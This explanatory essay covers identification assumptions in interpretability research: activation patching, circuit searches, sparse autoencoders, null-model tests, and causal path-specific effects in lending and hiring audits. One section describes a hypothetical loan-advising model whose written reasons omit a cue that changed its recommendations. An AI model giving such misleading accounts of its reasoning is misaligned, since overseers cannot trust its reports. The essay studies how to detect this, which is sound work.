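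A drawback of holding B fixed is that it creates a combination of activations that the network might never produce by itself. The test for hidden pathways has a related weakness. Liu and Chen warn that forcing neurons back into their normal ranges may make later layers compensate, so the test can overstate how much a patch depended on unusual activity.

In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the direction it had first found and from the direction in which the activations varied most. DAS still found directions that changed the answer in 24% to 33% of cases, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. They think the model probably spreads the genuine signal over many directions. If so, finding the behaviour intact after removing one direction would be poor evidence that the model does not use that direction.

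### Circuits that change with the settings

A circuit search usually keeps the components that matter most to a behaviour on a set of prompts. Researchers choose the prompts, what replaces the removed components, and how closely the circuit must match the full model. The dead-salmon paper cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues in which circuits varied with minor experimental choices, and another 2025 study in which circuits often failed to generalise.

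Some of this variation is sampling error, and some comes from using a different kind of prompt. Suppose a language model that screens loan applications has one component that detects missed payments described in letters and another that detects them in bank statements. A search on letters finds the first component, a search on statements finds the second, and a search on a mixed set finds both. Adding more letters would make the first result more precise but never reveal the second component. An auditor can separate the two sources of variation by repeating the search on a fresh sample of the same kind of prompt and then on a different kind.

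The rule for choosing which components to include also matters. In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues re-examined the components of GPT-2 that track the position of the names. They started with all the attention heads in layer 8 (heads move information between words) and left out one at a time. Omitting head 6 or head 10 did the most damage, which agrees with the circuit that earlier researchers published. But patching head 6 alone never switched the answer to the right name, and patching heads 6 and 10 together did so less than 20% of the time. In layer 9, patching only the most important head also failed, and the patch needed up to 11 heads to come close to its best performance.

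Asking which heads matter most yields two in layer 8, while asking which heads are enough yields a much longer list. Joshi and colleagues identify a similar gap when researchers patch a set of components, change the behaviour, and call the set "the mechanism". The experiment shows that changing these components is enough to shift the output on average, but not that the components are necessary.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

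A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Training balances reconstructing the activation accurately against keeping the sum of the feature values small. Researchers then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

A dictionary's size can change which features it contains. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) for text about loans, (0, 1) for text about refusals, and (1, 1) for text about refused loans. A dictionary with two features, "loan" and "refusal", reconstructs the third activation with both features at 1, a sum of 2. A dictionary with a third feature, halfway between the first two, reconstructs it using only that feature, at about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but training penalises larger sums. The larger dictionary therefore contains a "refused loan" feature that the smaller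 one lacks, although the model is the same.

Leask and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Lin and Liu summarise, tested this on real dictionaries. They trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on one model and inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were absent from the smaller one. Features in larger dictionaries could also break down into combinations of features from smaller ones, as "refused loan" does here.

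The missing third might mean only that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The second finding is a bigger problem for treating features as the model's basic units, because it leaves no obvious dictionary size at which to stop. Lin and Liu go too far when they argue that, without a single correct set of features, the choice is arbitrary up to rotation, because the preference for small sums excludes some alternatives. For example, if we turned the "loan" and "refusal" directions by 45 degrees, text about loans alone would need two features at about 0.71 each, a sum of 1.41 instead of 1. However, Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well.

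Even a stable, easily named feature may reveal little about what the model has learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers with random weights. One plausible reason is that the text itself has patterns. If a word always produces similar activations, a feature can respond to that word even though the network does nothing useful with it.

A random network used in this way is a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. The dead-salmon paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead fish and, using standard software, found brain activity that seemed to predict emotions in photographs. The paper's own example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could predict better than chance whether the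 review was positive.

The right baseline for a trained model is therefore the score on a random network, not chance. Narrower null models can test whether a result depends on one block of layers, by randomising that block, or on the later part of training, by using a half-trained copy. Scoring higher than a random network still does not show that a feature affects the model's answer, since a feature can reflect training without doing so.

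### The reasons a model gives

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text explains the answer, researchers often insert a cue into the prompt and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Suppose a model advises a bank on loans and recommends refusing 30% of a batch of applications. When an auditor adds a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, the rate rises to 70%, but the model's written reasons still mention only income and debts. Because the auditor controlled the note, the comparison shows that the note changed the model's recommendations. By the Tian-Pearl bounds, it turned an approval into a refusal for between 40% and 70% of applications. The written reasons therefore leave out something that affected the recommendations.

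The test does not show how the model reached its answer. Even if the reasoning mentioned the note, the model might have settled on a refusal before writing the reasoning, and the mention might have had no effect. Reasoning that omits the note could still contribute to the refusal. For example, the note might lead the model to describe the applicant's debts more harshly, and that description might then lead it to refuse.

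To find out, the auditor also has to intervene on the reasoning. One way is to take the reasoning the model wrote when the prompt included the note, paste it under the prompt without the note, and let the model answer.

| Prompt | Reasoning | Refusals if the effect runs mostly through the text | Refusals if it mostly bypasses the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without note | Written without note | 30% | 30% |
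| Without note | Written with note | 65% | 35% |
| With note | Written with note | 70% | 70% |

The middle row measures the path-specific effect of the note through the written reasoning. A result of 65% would show that the text matters to the answer, but the reasons in it could still be misleading, since they never mention the manager. A result of 35% would suggest that the model decides mostly by a route other than the text. Pasting text under a prompt that would not normally produce it is artificial, so this test, like activation patching, relies on an assumption, here that the model treats the pasted text as it treats its own.

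The dead-salmon paper cites studies from 2023 which found that a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful to its computation, because many plausible stories can justify the same answer. The problem also affects models that reason in internal activations instead of words. In work from 2026 that the paper cites, these hidden "thoughts" often did not cause the answers.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

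One response to this problem is that a unique explanation was never the goal. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic approach, set out by Nanda and colleagues in 2025, in which researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for their real goal and judge a method by how well it does on that task. Scores such as reconstruction accuracy matter less, because a sparse autoencoder can score well without revealing much about what the model has learned.

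The approach has had successes that required no proof of uniqueness. Concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, steering vectors (directions that researchers add to a model's activations) can make a model refuse requests, and simple classifiers can read sentiment from activations. An engineer who wants a chatbot to stop revealing account numbers may not care whether the fix works through the model's usual pathway. Liu and Chen agree that a hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that a patch controls behaviour, though they consider it harmful to claims about the natural mechanism.

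Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task may not carry over to new conditions. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, steering vectors that work badly on unfamiliar inputs, and classifiers built on sparse autoencoders that lose accuracy when the data change. They argue that identification shows which assumption to check before relying on a method, and what kind of failure to expect if that assumption is false.

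Suppose a bank wants to detect angry messages from a model's activations, and every angry message in its training data is about fees. A direction that tracks anger and one that tracks complaints about fees fit the data equally well, and new messages from the same source won't distinguish them. When customers later write angry messages about a broken app, a detector that learned to track complaints about fees will miss those messages.

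Some methods can rule out this ambiguity under stated conditions. Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and others proposed in 2025, learn from pairs of texts that differ in one or more unknown concepts. If the concepts vary enough across pairs, the method provably recovers each of them, apart from their order and scale. It cannot separate tone from topic if the two always change together. Someone who knows this condition can see the problem in the bank's data before deploying the detector.

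A pragmatist could rightly answer that the bank just needs a better test, with calm messages about fees and angry messages about other things. The identification condition calls for the same data, but stating it lets the bank know which messages to collect before a customer exposes the gap. Still, the failures that Joshi and colleagues list show only that success on one task often does not transfer. To show that identified features transfer better, researchers would have to compare identified and unidentified features on the same new data.

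The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Joshi and colleagues propose matching the required precision to the task rather than demanding a unique answer for every purpose. For a two-category classifier, the representation can vary in any way that keeps the categories separable by a straight boundary. Steering requires identifying the group of dimensions that represents a concept, but not the right coordinates within that group. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual element, so an ambiguity that is harmless for steering could make the edit change the wrong thing. They say experiments are still needed to determine how little precision each task can tolerate in practice.

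## How a stated assumption becomes a test

An auditor can test an assumption only if somebody has written it down. Interpretability researchers often don't write theirs down, although nobody has a good measure of how often.

### How often researchers state their assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu reviewed ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing (training a simple classifier to read a concept from a model's activations). None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them.

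Eight of the ten papers wholly or partly substituted a validation score for an assumption. Suppose a researcher patches one component of the bank's model, sees refusals fall from 40% to 25%, and concludes that this component produces refusals. The fall of 15 percentage points is a validation score. The researcher hasn't stated the assumption that the patch worked through pathways the model normally uses, and the score would look the same if that assumption were false. The other two papers, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, kept scores and assumptions apart, and both were about how such scores can mislead.

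Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them all. They accept that the counts do not estimate how common the problem is.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to thirty papers with two coders, and neither coder found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, so they could not check the methods sections and would probably have counted zero whatever the papers contained. Lin and Liu call the absence of these sections their robust finding, but it is the finding the extension was least able to test.

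The coders also judged whether each paper partly disclosed its assumptions. They agreed on 57% of papers, which gives a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise. A simpler explanation is that the coders were looking in abstracts for assumptions that authors usually state elsewhere. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper substituted a score for an assumption. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the thirty papers as doing so, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements.

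Joshi and colleagues' *Position* paper includes a pilot study that used full texts. Language models annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, and 53.5% had wording that could imply more than the method supports. A more lenient rule for conventional phrases such as "the circuit" reduced this to 47%. When seven models repeated the classification from the same instructions, the figures ranged from 34% to 66%.

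Part of the gap may arise because the instructions treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, the strongest kind, while the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer to authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Joshi and colleagues also say the figure should not count as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

Individual papers can also be hard to code. Lin and Liu report that Wang and colleagues, who published the GPT-2 circuit for the task with two names, did not state that their circuit covers every pathway. But *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits Wang and colleagues' paper with introducing a test of completeness. If we remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still behave alike. A backup pathway outside the circuit could make them behave differently. A score can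 therefore test an assumption, provided somebody states which assumption it tests and what score would count against it.

### What Lin and Liu want authors to disclose

The norm that Lin and Liu propose has five parts. An author should:

1. say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association;
2. name the identification strategy behind any causal claim;
3. number the identification assumptions in a section of their own, with the reasons and evidence for each;
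4. for each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusions change when it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers state their identification strategy at the start of a paper. The norm does not require any particular theory of causation, and researchers who make no causal claim can ignore most of it.

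The table lists the assumptions stated for each method. The last column, added here, gives an example of a result that would count against at least one of them.

| Method | Assumptions | A result that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components cover every causal pathway. The patch activates no dormant pathway. The score measures the behaviour in question. | The behaviour survives when the components are off. |
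| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own. They cannot be split further. Each stands for one concept. Together they include everything that affects the behaviour. | A feature breaks down into features from another dictionary. |
| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention. The search found a real match and not an artefact. | An untrained network matches the algorithm equally well. |
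| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects the concept. | A new classifier can still read the concept after the ablation. |

Lin and Liu want Wang and colleagues to list the three patching assumptions for the GPT-2 circuit and test the first two, and criticise them for not addressing the concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised. This is unfair to the original paper, since Makelov and colleagues published later, but it shows how a numbered list of assumptions would have given reviewers something specific to question.

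A requirement to state assumptions could easily produce boilerplate, as Lin and Liu recognise. For example, "Our intervention isolates the mechanism" would satisfy a careless reviewer but gives nobody anything to check. "Patching this component activates no neuron that is silent on ordinary prompts" is much more useful, because anyone with the model can look for a counterexample.

### A procedure for auditors

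Most identification assumptions rule out a rival explanation. For example, assuming that a component has no backup rules out every explanation in which another component could take over. An auditor can test an assumption by working out what the rival explanation predicts and checking whether the prediction holds.

1. State the claim and the estimand.
2. List the rival explanations that fit the evidence so far.
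3. Find an intervention for which the rivals predict different results, and write down the predictions.
4. Run the intervention.
5. Report every explanation that survives, along with the tests that eliminated the others.

The predictions should come before the result, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits a number one has already seen.

In one example, a network receives an input of 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1. Somebody claims that the output copies A. The estimand is the output the network would give if the input stayed at 1 and A, B or both were set to 0. All four explanations on the list correctly predict the output of 1 when nobody intervenes.

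| Explanation | A off | B off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output copies A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output copies B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output is A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output reads the input directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the auditor switches off A and the output stays at 1, which refutes the original claim. The auditor then restores A and switches off B, and the output again stays at 1, so it does not copy B either. The auditor still cannot conclude that neither unit matters, because two explanations remain. The output may be "A or B", in which case the two units together carry the whole signal, or it may depend directly on the input, in which case they carry none of it. Of the tests in the table, only switching off both units can distinguish these explanations.

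The difference would matter if the input recorded whether an applicant lives in a certain postcode, and a regulator ordered the bank to stop using that information. Deleting both units would be enough if the output is "A or B", but if the output depends directly on the input, the bank could delete both and still refuse the same people.

### What the example still assumes

One remaining assumption is that setting a unit to 0 turns it off. The units in the example are either 0 or 1, but real activations can take many values, and 0 may not mean "off". Suppose A is −2 when the input is 1 and 3 when the input is 0, and the rest of the network responds to any value below 1 as it would to −2. If we set A to 0 while the input is 1, the output stays the same, and we might wrongly conclude that A has no effect.

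Chen and colleagues describe three common ways to switch off a component. Zero ablation sets it to 0, noise ablation gives it a random value, and interchange ablation gives it the value it has on a slightly altered input with a different correct answer. Here, interchange ablation would set A to 3, the value that actually represents an input of 0 in this network. An auditor can repeat each test with all three methods. If the results agree, the conclusion does not depend on which method is used. If they differ, the auditor has to justify one method or report the disagreement.

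The other remaining assumption is that the list of rivals is complete. Suppose the tests give 1, 1, 0, as "A or B" predicts. A rule that outputs 1 whenever at least two of A, B and the input are 1 would give the same results, because switching off one unit leaves two of the three at 1, and switching off both leaves only the input. We can distinguish the two rules by giving the network an input of 0 and forcing A to 1. The output should then be 1 under "A or B" and 0 under the "at least two" rule.

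Results of 1, 1, 1 would be ambiguous too, because the output might depend directly on the input or on a third unit, C, that also copies the input.

Further tests of the listed explanations cannot prove that the list is complete. In a small network, an auditor with the weights can trace every connection into the output and see whether a unit like C exists. Tracing connections helps much less in a language model, because the residual stream carries information past every component and so nearly always provides another route to the output.

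### Looking for backups in GPT-2

The number of joint tests grows quickly with the number of units. Twenty units make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, and a language model has far more than twenty components. Chen and colleagues propose an approach that requires less testing by combining two kinds of intervention.

In noising, the researcher runs the model on an ordinary input and replaces one component's value with its value from the altered input. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the altered input and restores one component's ordinary value. If we treat the altered input as 0 in the example with A and B, the two interventions reveal different rules.

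| Rule for the output | Noising: start with both on, switch one off | Denoising: start with both off, switch one on |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| A and B | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 0 |
| A plus B | Falls from 2 to 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |

Most circuit searches use only noising, so they can miss backups. Chen and colleagues search with both noising and denoising, then compare the connections each finds. They label a connection "or" if only denoising finds it, "and" if only noising finds it, and "adder" if both do.

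They checked these labels in GPT-2 Small, on the task with two names, by removing one or two connections into the same component. The results fit the labels. Removing one "or" connection changed the output very little. Removing one "and" connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two "adder" connections did much more damage than removing one. The "or" connections also came almost entirely from components that earlier researchers had assigned the same function, as one would expect of backups.

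The labels depend on assumptions. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some "adder" connections will get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues keep about the same number in each. They also treat every circuit as a combination of these three kinds of rule. But a neuron with a threshold could activate only when at least two of its three inputs are on. Switching off one input when all three are on would not change its output, nor would switching on one when all three are off. Testing components one at a time would therefore miss this rule.

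The combined search also does not reproduce the model's output any better than noising alone, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. But removing the circuits it finds damages the behaviour more, which suggests that fewer backups remain outside them.

### Queries, admissible explanations and a measure of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to describe these tests. Its framework treats an explanation as a simpler model that predicts how the network would answer a set of questions. A researcher has to make three choices:

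- the queries, meaning the questions about the network that the explanation should answer, and how much weight each receives;
- the admissible explanations, such as all circuits below a certain size;
- the measure of error, which says how far a predicted answer is from the network's actual answer.

The overall error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

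where D is the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest overall error, apart from any differences that the researcher has declared harmless in advance. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme. It equals 1 − L when the queries are swaps between pairs of inputs, each with equal weight, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

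Suppose the network with units A and B computes "A or B". The table shows each explanation's error when the queries have equal weight.

| Explanation | Queries: A off, B off | Queries: A off, B off, both off |
|---|---|---|
| Output copies A | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Output copies B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Output is A or B | 0 | 0 |
| Output reads the input directly | 0 | 1/3 |

With two queries, two explanations tie, so the answer should be the equivalence class containing both. Adding the joint test leaves only one. In general, when some admissible explanation answers every query correctly, adding a query can shrink the set of explanations with no errors but never enlarge it.

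A researcher could also break the tie by declaring that only explanations involving A or B are admissible. Two queries would then be enough to select "A or B", but only because the researcher had excluded its rival by hand. The dead-salmon paper does not forbid this, but it asks researchers to report the restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding.

If even the best explanation on the list has a large error, the right one is probably missing from it. A small error is less informative, as the paper's worked example shows. An appendix describes the network behind the earlier story of the bank's two neurons, A and B. The candidate explanations are circuits containing A alone, B alone, both or neither. When the only query is how the network behaves on its natural inputs, the first three tie with zero error.

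Adding queries that force one unit at a time to 0 or 1 restores identifiability, as it did for the bank's neurons. If half the inputs are 1 and all five queries have equal weight, A alone and B alone each have an error of 0.2, while the circuit with both units has an error of 0.

None of these candidates includes a direct connection from the input to the output. Suppose we add one to the network, so that the output is 1 if A, B or the input is 1. The circuit with both units is still the only candidate that answers all five queries correctly, but it omits the direct connection, which can produce an output of 1 without either unit. Switching off both units on an input of 1 would expose the omission, because the network would still output 1. Identifiability therefore guarantees a single answer only among the explanations that the researcher allowed.

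### Comparing a network with one that lacks the mechanism

Another rival belongs on nearly every list: that the method would have produced an equally good explanation of a network with nothing to explain. A comparison with null models, such as the random networks described earlier, tests this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (1 + number of null models)

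If none of 20 null models scores as well as the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If every null model gets the same perfect score as the real network, p is 1. This would have happened with the flexible alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues, which fitted untrained language models perfectly.

The paper's demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT contains an easy problem and a harder one. The easy one comes from testing for correlations between the sentiment of film-review sentences and the main directions in which each layer's activations vary. Several correlations pass the 5% threshold, but about five in every hundred unrelated quantities would pass by chance, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The paper deliberately omits this correction to imitate the salmon analysis.

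The classifier that beat chance on the random network is the harder problem. In a larger experiment, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT, classifiers on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, yet the test could not distinguish any of those layers from the random copies. Presumably, much of the information about sentiment was in the words themselves and survived the random layers. This classifier's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment, though the result does not rule out that it did.

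Parts of speech gave a more positive result, since the middle layers of the trained model did beat the random copies.

The choice of null model determines what a comparison can test. In a third experiment, researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produce in Pythia-160m. They kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Activations after the random layers accounted for about 38%, while those after the trained layers accounted for slightly more than the embeddings did. Much of the model's apparent map of the world was therefore already in the embeddings. A comparison with a fully random network could not have separated the contribution of the embeddings from that of the later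 layers.

Auditors can also randomise the method instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of a sparse autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. In one version, the random part was the direction that represents each feature, and in another it was the pattern that determines which texts activate the feature. If the usual scores depend on learning the right features, these versions should score much worse than a fully trained one. On activations from two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the differences were small.

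| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Activations reconstructed (share of variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of interpreting features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Some of the evidence comes from a less constrained version, in which each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space of more than two thousand dimensions, directions can still learn a lot within that limit, so a good score from this version is weaker evidence against the trained features. Even the fully fixed versions learned something, because the rest of the autoencoder could adapt. The comparison shows that good scores on these measures don't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, but it doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless.

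Auditors can use null models to check whether a method finds something when there is nothing to find, but they also need to check whether it finds a mechanism that is known to be there. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features. An auditor who relied on variance explained would not have noticed that most of the other features were missing.

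In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains any unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand had the expected properties, while circuits discovered in trained models had them to varying degrees. Because the hand-built circuits did well, a poor result for a discovered circuit is less likely to reflect a flaw in the tests.

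Beating a null model rules out only one alternative explanation. Few random networks would reliably copy their input to their output, so a network that does so would easily beat the null model. The auditor would still not know whether the output was "A or B" or a direct copy of the input.

### When no test can reach an assumption

An assumption that cannot be tested directly may still have consequences that an auditor can check. For example, the assumption that the income badge never hurts an applicant limits the possible approval rate. If the auditor cannot check any consequence, they can vary the assumption, report bounds or narrow the claim.

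To vary an assumption, the auditor works out how badly it would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Take the patch that reduced refusals from 40% to 25%, and suppose that it turned no approvals into refusals. Let s be the share of changed decisions that came about through a pathway the model does not normally use. The part of the reduction that reflects the model's normal computation is then

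15 × (1 − s) percentage points

If the auditor claims that the component normally accounts for at least 10 points of refusals, the claim holds as long as s is no more than one third. The auditor may not know s, but experiments on similar models can suggest plausible values. In Liu and Chen's standard patching searches, the share of suspect successes was mostly under 1%, but it was about 30% in one search. At 30%, the component would still account for 10.5 points, so the claim would hold, but only narrowly. Liu and Chen's check could also miss some hidden pathways. In audits that use data about people, the same reasoning can show how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn a result.

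Bounds are more useful when part of the evidence is missing. Suppose a bank has refused 1,000 applications and selects 800 of them for an auditor to test. In 720 of these, switching off both units A and B turns the refusal into an approval, but switching off either one alone does not. The 200 untested applications might all behave this way, or none of them might. So the two units back each other up in between 72% and 92% of the 1,000 refusals.

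If the auditor had picked the 800 at random, the estimate would be close to 90%, with a small margin for sampling error. The range is wide because the auditor does not assume that the bank's selection is representative. Even so, an auditor who only needs to know whether backups affect most refusals can answer yes without that assumption.

Narrowing the claim means dropping the part that depends on the assumption. "The model refuses loans because of A and B" could become "On these 720 applications, switching off both A and B reversed the refusal, but switching off either one alone did not." The narrower claim does not cover the other 280 applications or any pathways that nobody tested.

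The checklist from Joshi and colleagues helps with this kind of rewriting. Authors using it state what they measured, whether their evidence concerns association, intervention or counterfactuals, and which of these the claim requires. If the evidence falls short, they should run a stronger test or weaken the claim. They then list the alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to check robustness, and the models, tasks and inputs to which the claim applies.

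A claim can become too narrow to answer the original question. An applicant whose refusal is among the 200 that the bank withheld learns nothing about their own case from results on the other 800. The auditor should tell this applicant that the reason for the refusal is still unknown, and that testing the application is the next step towards finding it.

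## Audits of decision systems that depend on a causal graph

When a lender approves men more often than women, an auditor can measure the gap from the lender's records. To explain the gap, the auditor needs a causal graph that connects gender to income, debt and the other factors the lender considers. Most of that graph describes people's lives rather than software, so the auditor cannot change one factor and rerun the case.

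### Direct, mediated and path-specific effects

Suppose a bank takes 3 points off every woman's score, and women in its area earn less than men. In the equations below, "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The debt equation is the low-pay model from the earlier loan example.

income = 34 − 4 × woman + noise

debt = 26 − 0.5 × income + noise

score = 50 + income − 2 × debt − 3 × woman

On average, women score 11 points less than men, and the difference arises along three paths.

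| Path | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Gender → score | −3 |
| Gender → income → score | −4 |
| Gender → income → debt → score | −4 |

The direct effect is −3, because the bank's deduction reaches the score without passing through any other variable. The mediated effect is −8, which passes through income, whether or not it then passes through debt. A path-specific effect covers only chosen paths, such as the −4 that passes through income and then debt. An auditor who accepts low income as a reason for a low score, but not the deduction, would measure only the direct effect.

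We can read these effects off the equations because every relationship is linear. For other relationships, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, define a path-specific effect by switching arrows on and off. An arrow that is on carries the value its starting variable takes after the change, while one that is off carries the value that variable would have had without the change. To get the direct effect of gender, we switch on only the arrow from gender to score, so income and debt stay as they would have been for a man.

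### A path that experiments cannot measure

Some of these effects are not identifiable even from perfect experiments. Avin and colleagues prove this with two small models, presented here as a hiring process.

An employer sends 60 applications to a first reviewer, who grades each one high or low. A second reviewer sees that grade and copies it. The employer makes an offer to every candidate with at least one high grade, and to half of the others, chosen at random. Each application carries either a man's or a woman's name, which the employer can assign at random. The first reviewer gives 40 high grades when all 60 applications carry men's names, and 20 when they all carry women's names. At least two accounts of the candidates fit these results.

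| Kind of candidate | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High grade only with a man's name | 40 | 20 |
| High grade only with a woman's name | 20 | 0 |
| High grade with either name | 0 | 20 |
| Low grade with either name | 0 | 20 |

Under both accounts, the employer makes 50 offers on average when the names are men's and 40 when they are women's. The accounts also predict the same results for every other experiment, including those in which the employer overwrites one or both grades.

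Suppose the employer wants to know how much of the name's effect passes through the second reviewer. To find out, we have to show the second reviewer the grade the first reviewer would give each candidate with a woman's name, while showing the employer the grade the first reviewer would give with a man's name. Under account 1, every candidate then has one high grade, so there are 60 offers, 10 more than with men's names throughout. Under account 2, 40 candidates have a high grade and half of the other 20 are lucky, so there are 50 offers and the path has no effect.

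Avin and colleagues call the first reviewer's grade a recanting witness, because it has to behave as if the name were a woman's on one path and a man's on the other. In general, a recanting witness is a variable that the cause affects along a path that is on, and that affects the outcome along one path that is on and another that is off. Experiments cannot identify the effect if there is a recanting witness, but they can if there is none and no hidden variable affects two of the variables in the graph. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the rule to graphs with hidden common causes, where a group of connected variables can act as the witness.

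As with the income badge, a human reviewer cannot judge the same case afresh under both conditions. The experiments still limit the effect to between 0 and 10 extra offers, and the two accounts correspond to the ends of that range. If we assume that a woman's name never raises a grade, the effect is 0.

Income is a witness in the loan example because it affects the score both directly and through debt. Linear equations avoid the problem, as Avin and colleagues note, because the effect along a path is then the product of its coefficients. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph that, in the loan example, would add an arrow from gender to debt. Gender would then affect the score along four paths. Without assuming linearity, an auditor can still identify the effect along the direct path and the effect along the path through debt alone.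 The auditor cannot separate the effects along the two paths through income, but can identify their combined effect.

Even these results depend on assumptions about circumstances that never occur together. To identify the path through debt alone when income is on record, *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) assumes that certain variables are independent across different counterfactual worlds. For example, the debt a woman would have had with a man's income must be unrelated to that income, apart from what the records explain. No experiment can test this directly, because no one can observe the same person both as a woman and as a man.

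### What a missing variable does to the estimate

An auditor more often faces a simpler problem, which is that the lender considered something the records leave out. Suppose women score 6 points less than men with the same income and debt. If loan officers also reward long employment, and the auditor has no data on it, the measured gap mixes two things:

measured gap = direct effect + (points per year of employment × difference in years)

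The difference in years is women's average minus men's, among people with the same income and debt. This is the omitted-variable formula from the university example, applied to two groups. If each year adds 2 points and women have 1.5 years fewer, employment accounts for −3 of the −6 points, and the direct effect is −3. If women instead have one year more, the direct effect is −8, so the −6 figure, which omits employment, understates the discrimination.

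The auditor has neither number, but can work out which combinations would change the conclusion.

| Points per year | Women have 1 year fewer | 2 years fewer | 3 years fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

The product has to reach 6 before the direct effect disappears. An auditor can then ask whether that is plausible. If officers add only 1 point per year for a similar recorded variable, such as time at the current address, women would probably need to have about six fewer years of employment than men on the same pay. The lender now knows that it needs evidence of this gap, and it may be able to provide it.

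This is the simplest form of sensitivity analysis. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) trace sensitivity analysis back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on whether something other than smoking could explain the link between cigarettes and lung cancer. They point out that fitting a model of the hidden variable can't replace it, because the data don't determine how strong the confounding is.

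### Hidden confounding in a model designed to be fair

Kilbertus and colleagues apply the idea to counterfactual fairness. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group, with all the effects of that change carried through the causal graph.

In one example, a model predicts the first-year grades of law students in the United States. In the assumed graph, race affects earlier grades and admission test scores, and earlier grades also affect test scores. To make the prediction fair, the model uses only the residuals, the parts of each student's earlier grades and test score that their causes in the graph do not predict. If the graph is right, changing a student's race would not change these residuals.

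A hidden factor, such as tutoring, could raise both grades and test scores. The residuals would then be correlated, the fitted equations would be wrong, and the supposedly fair prediction could change with race after all. The sensitivity analysis takes five steps:

1. Fit the model with no hidden factor and train the fair predictor on its residuals.
2. Choose a correlation between the noise in grades and the noise in test scores, and fit the model again.
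3. Use the new model to work out each student's grades and test score had their race been different.
4. Put those values through the original fair predictor.
5. Average the squared change in the predictions, then repeat with other correlations.

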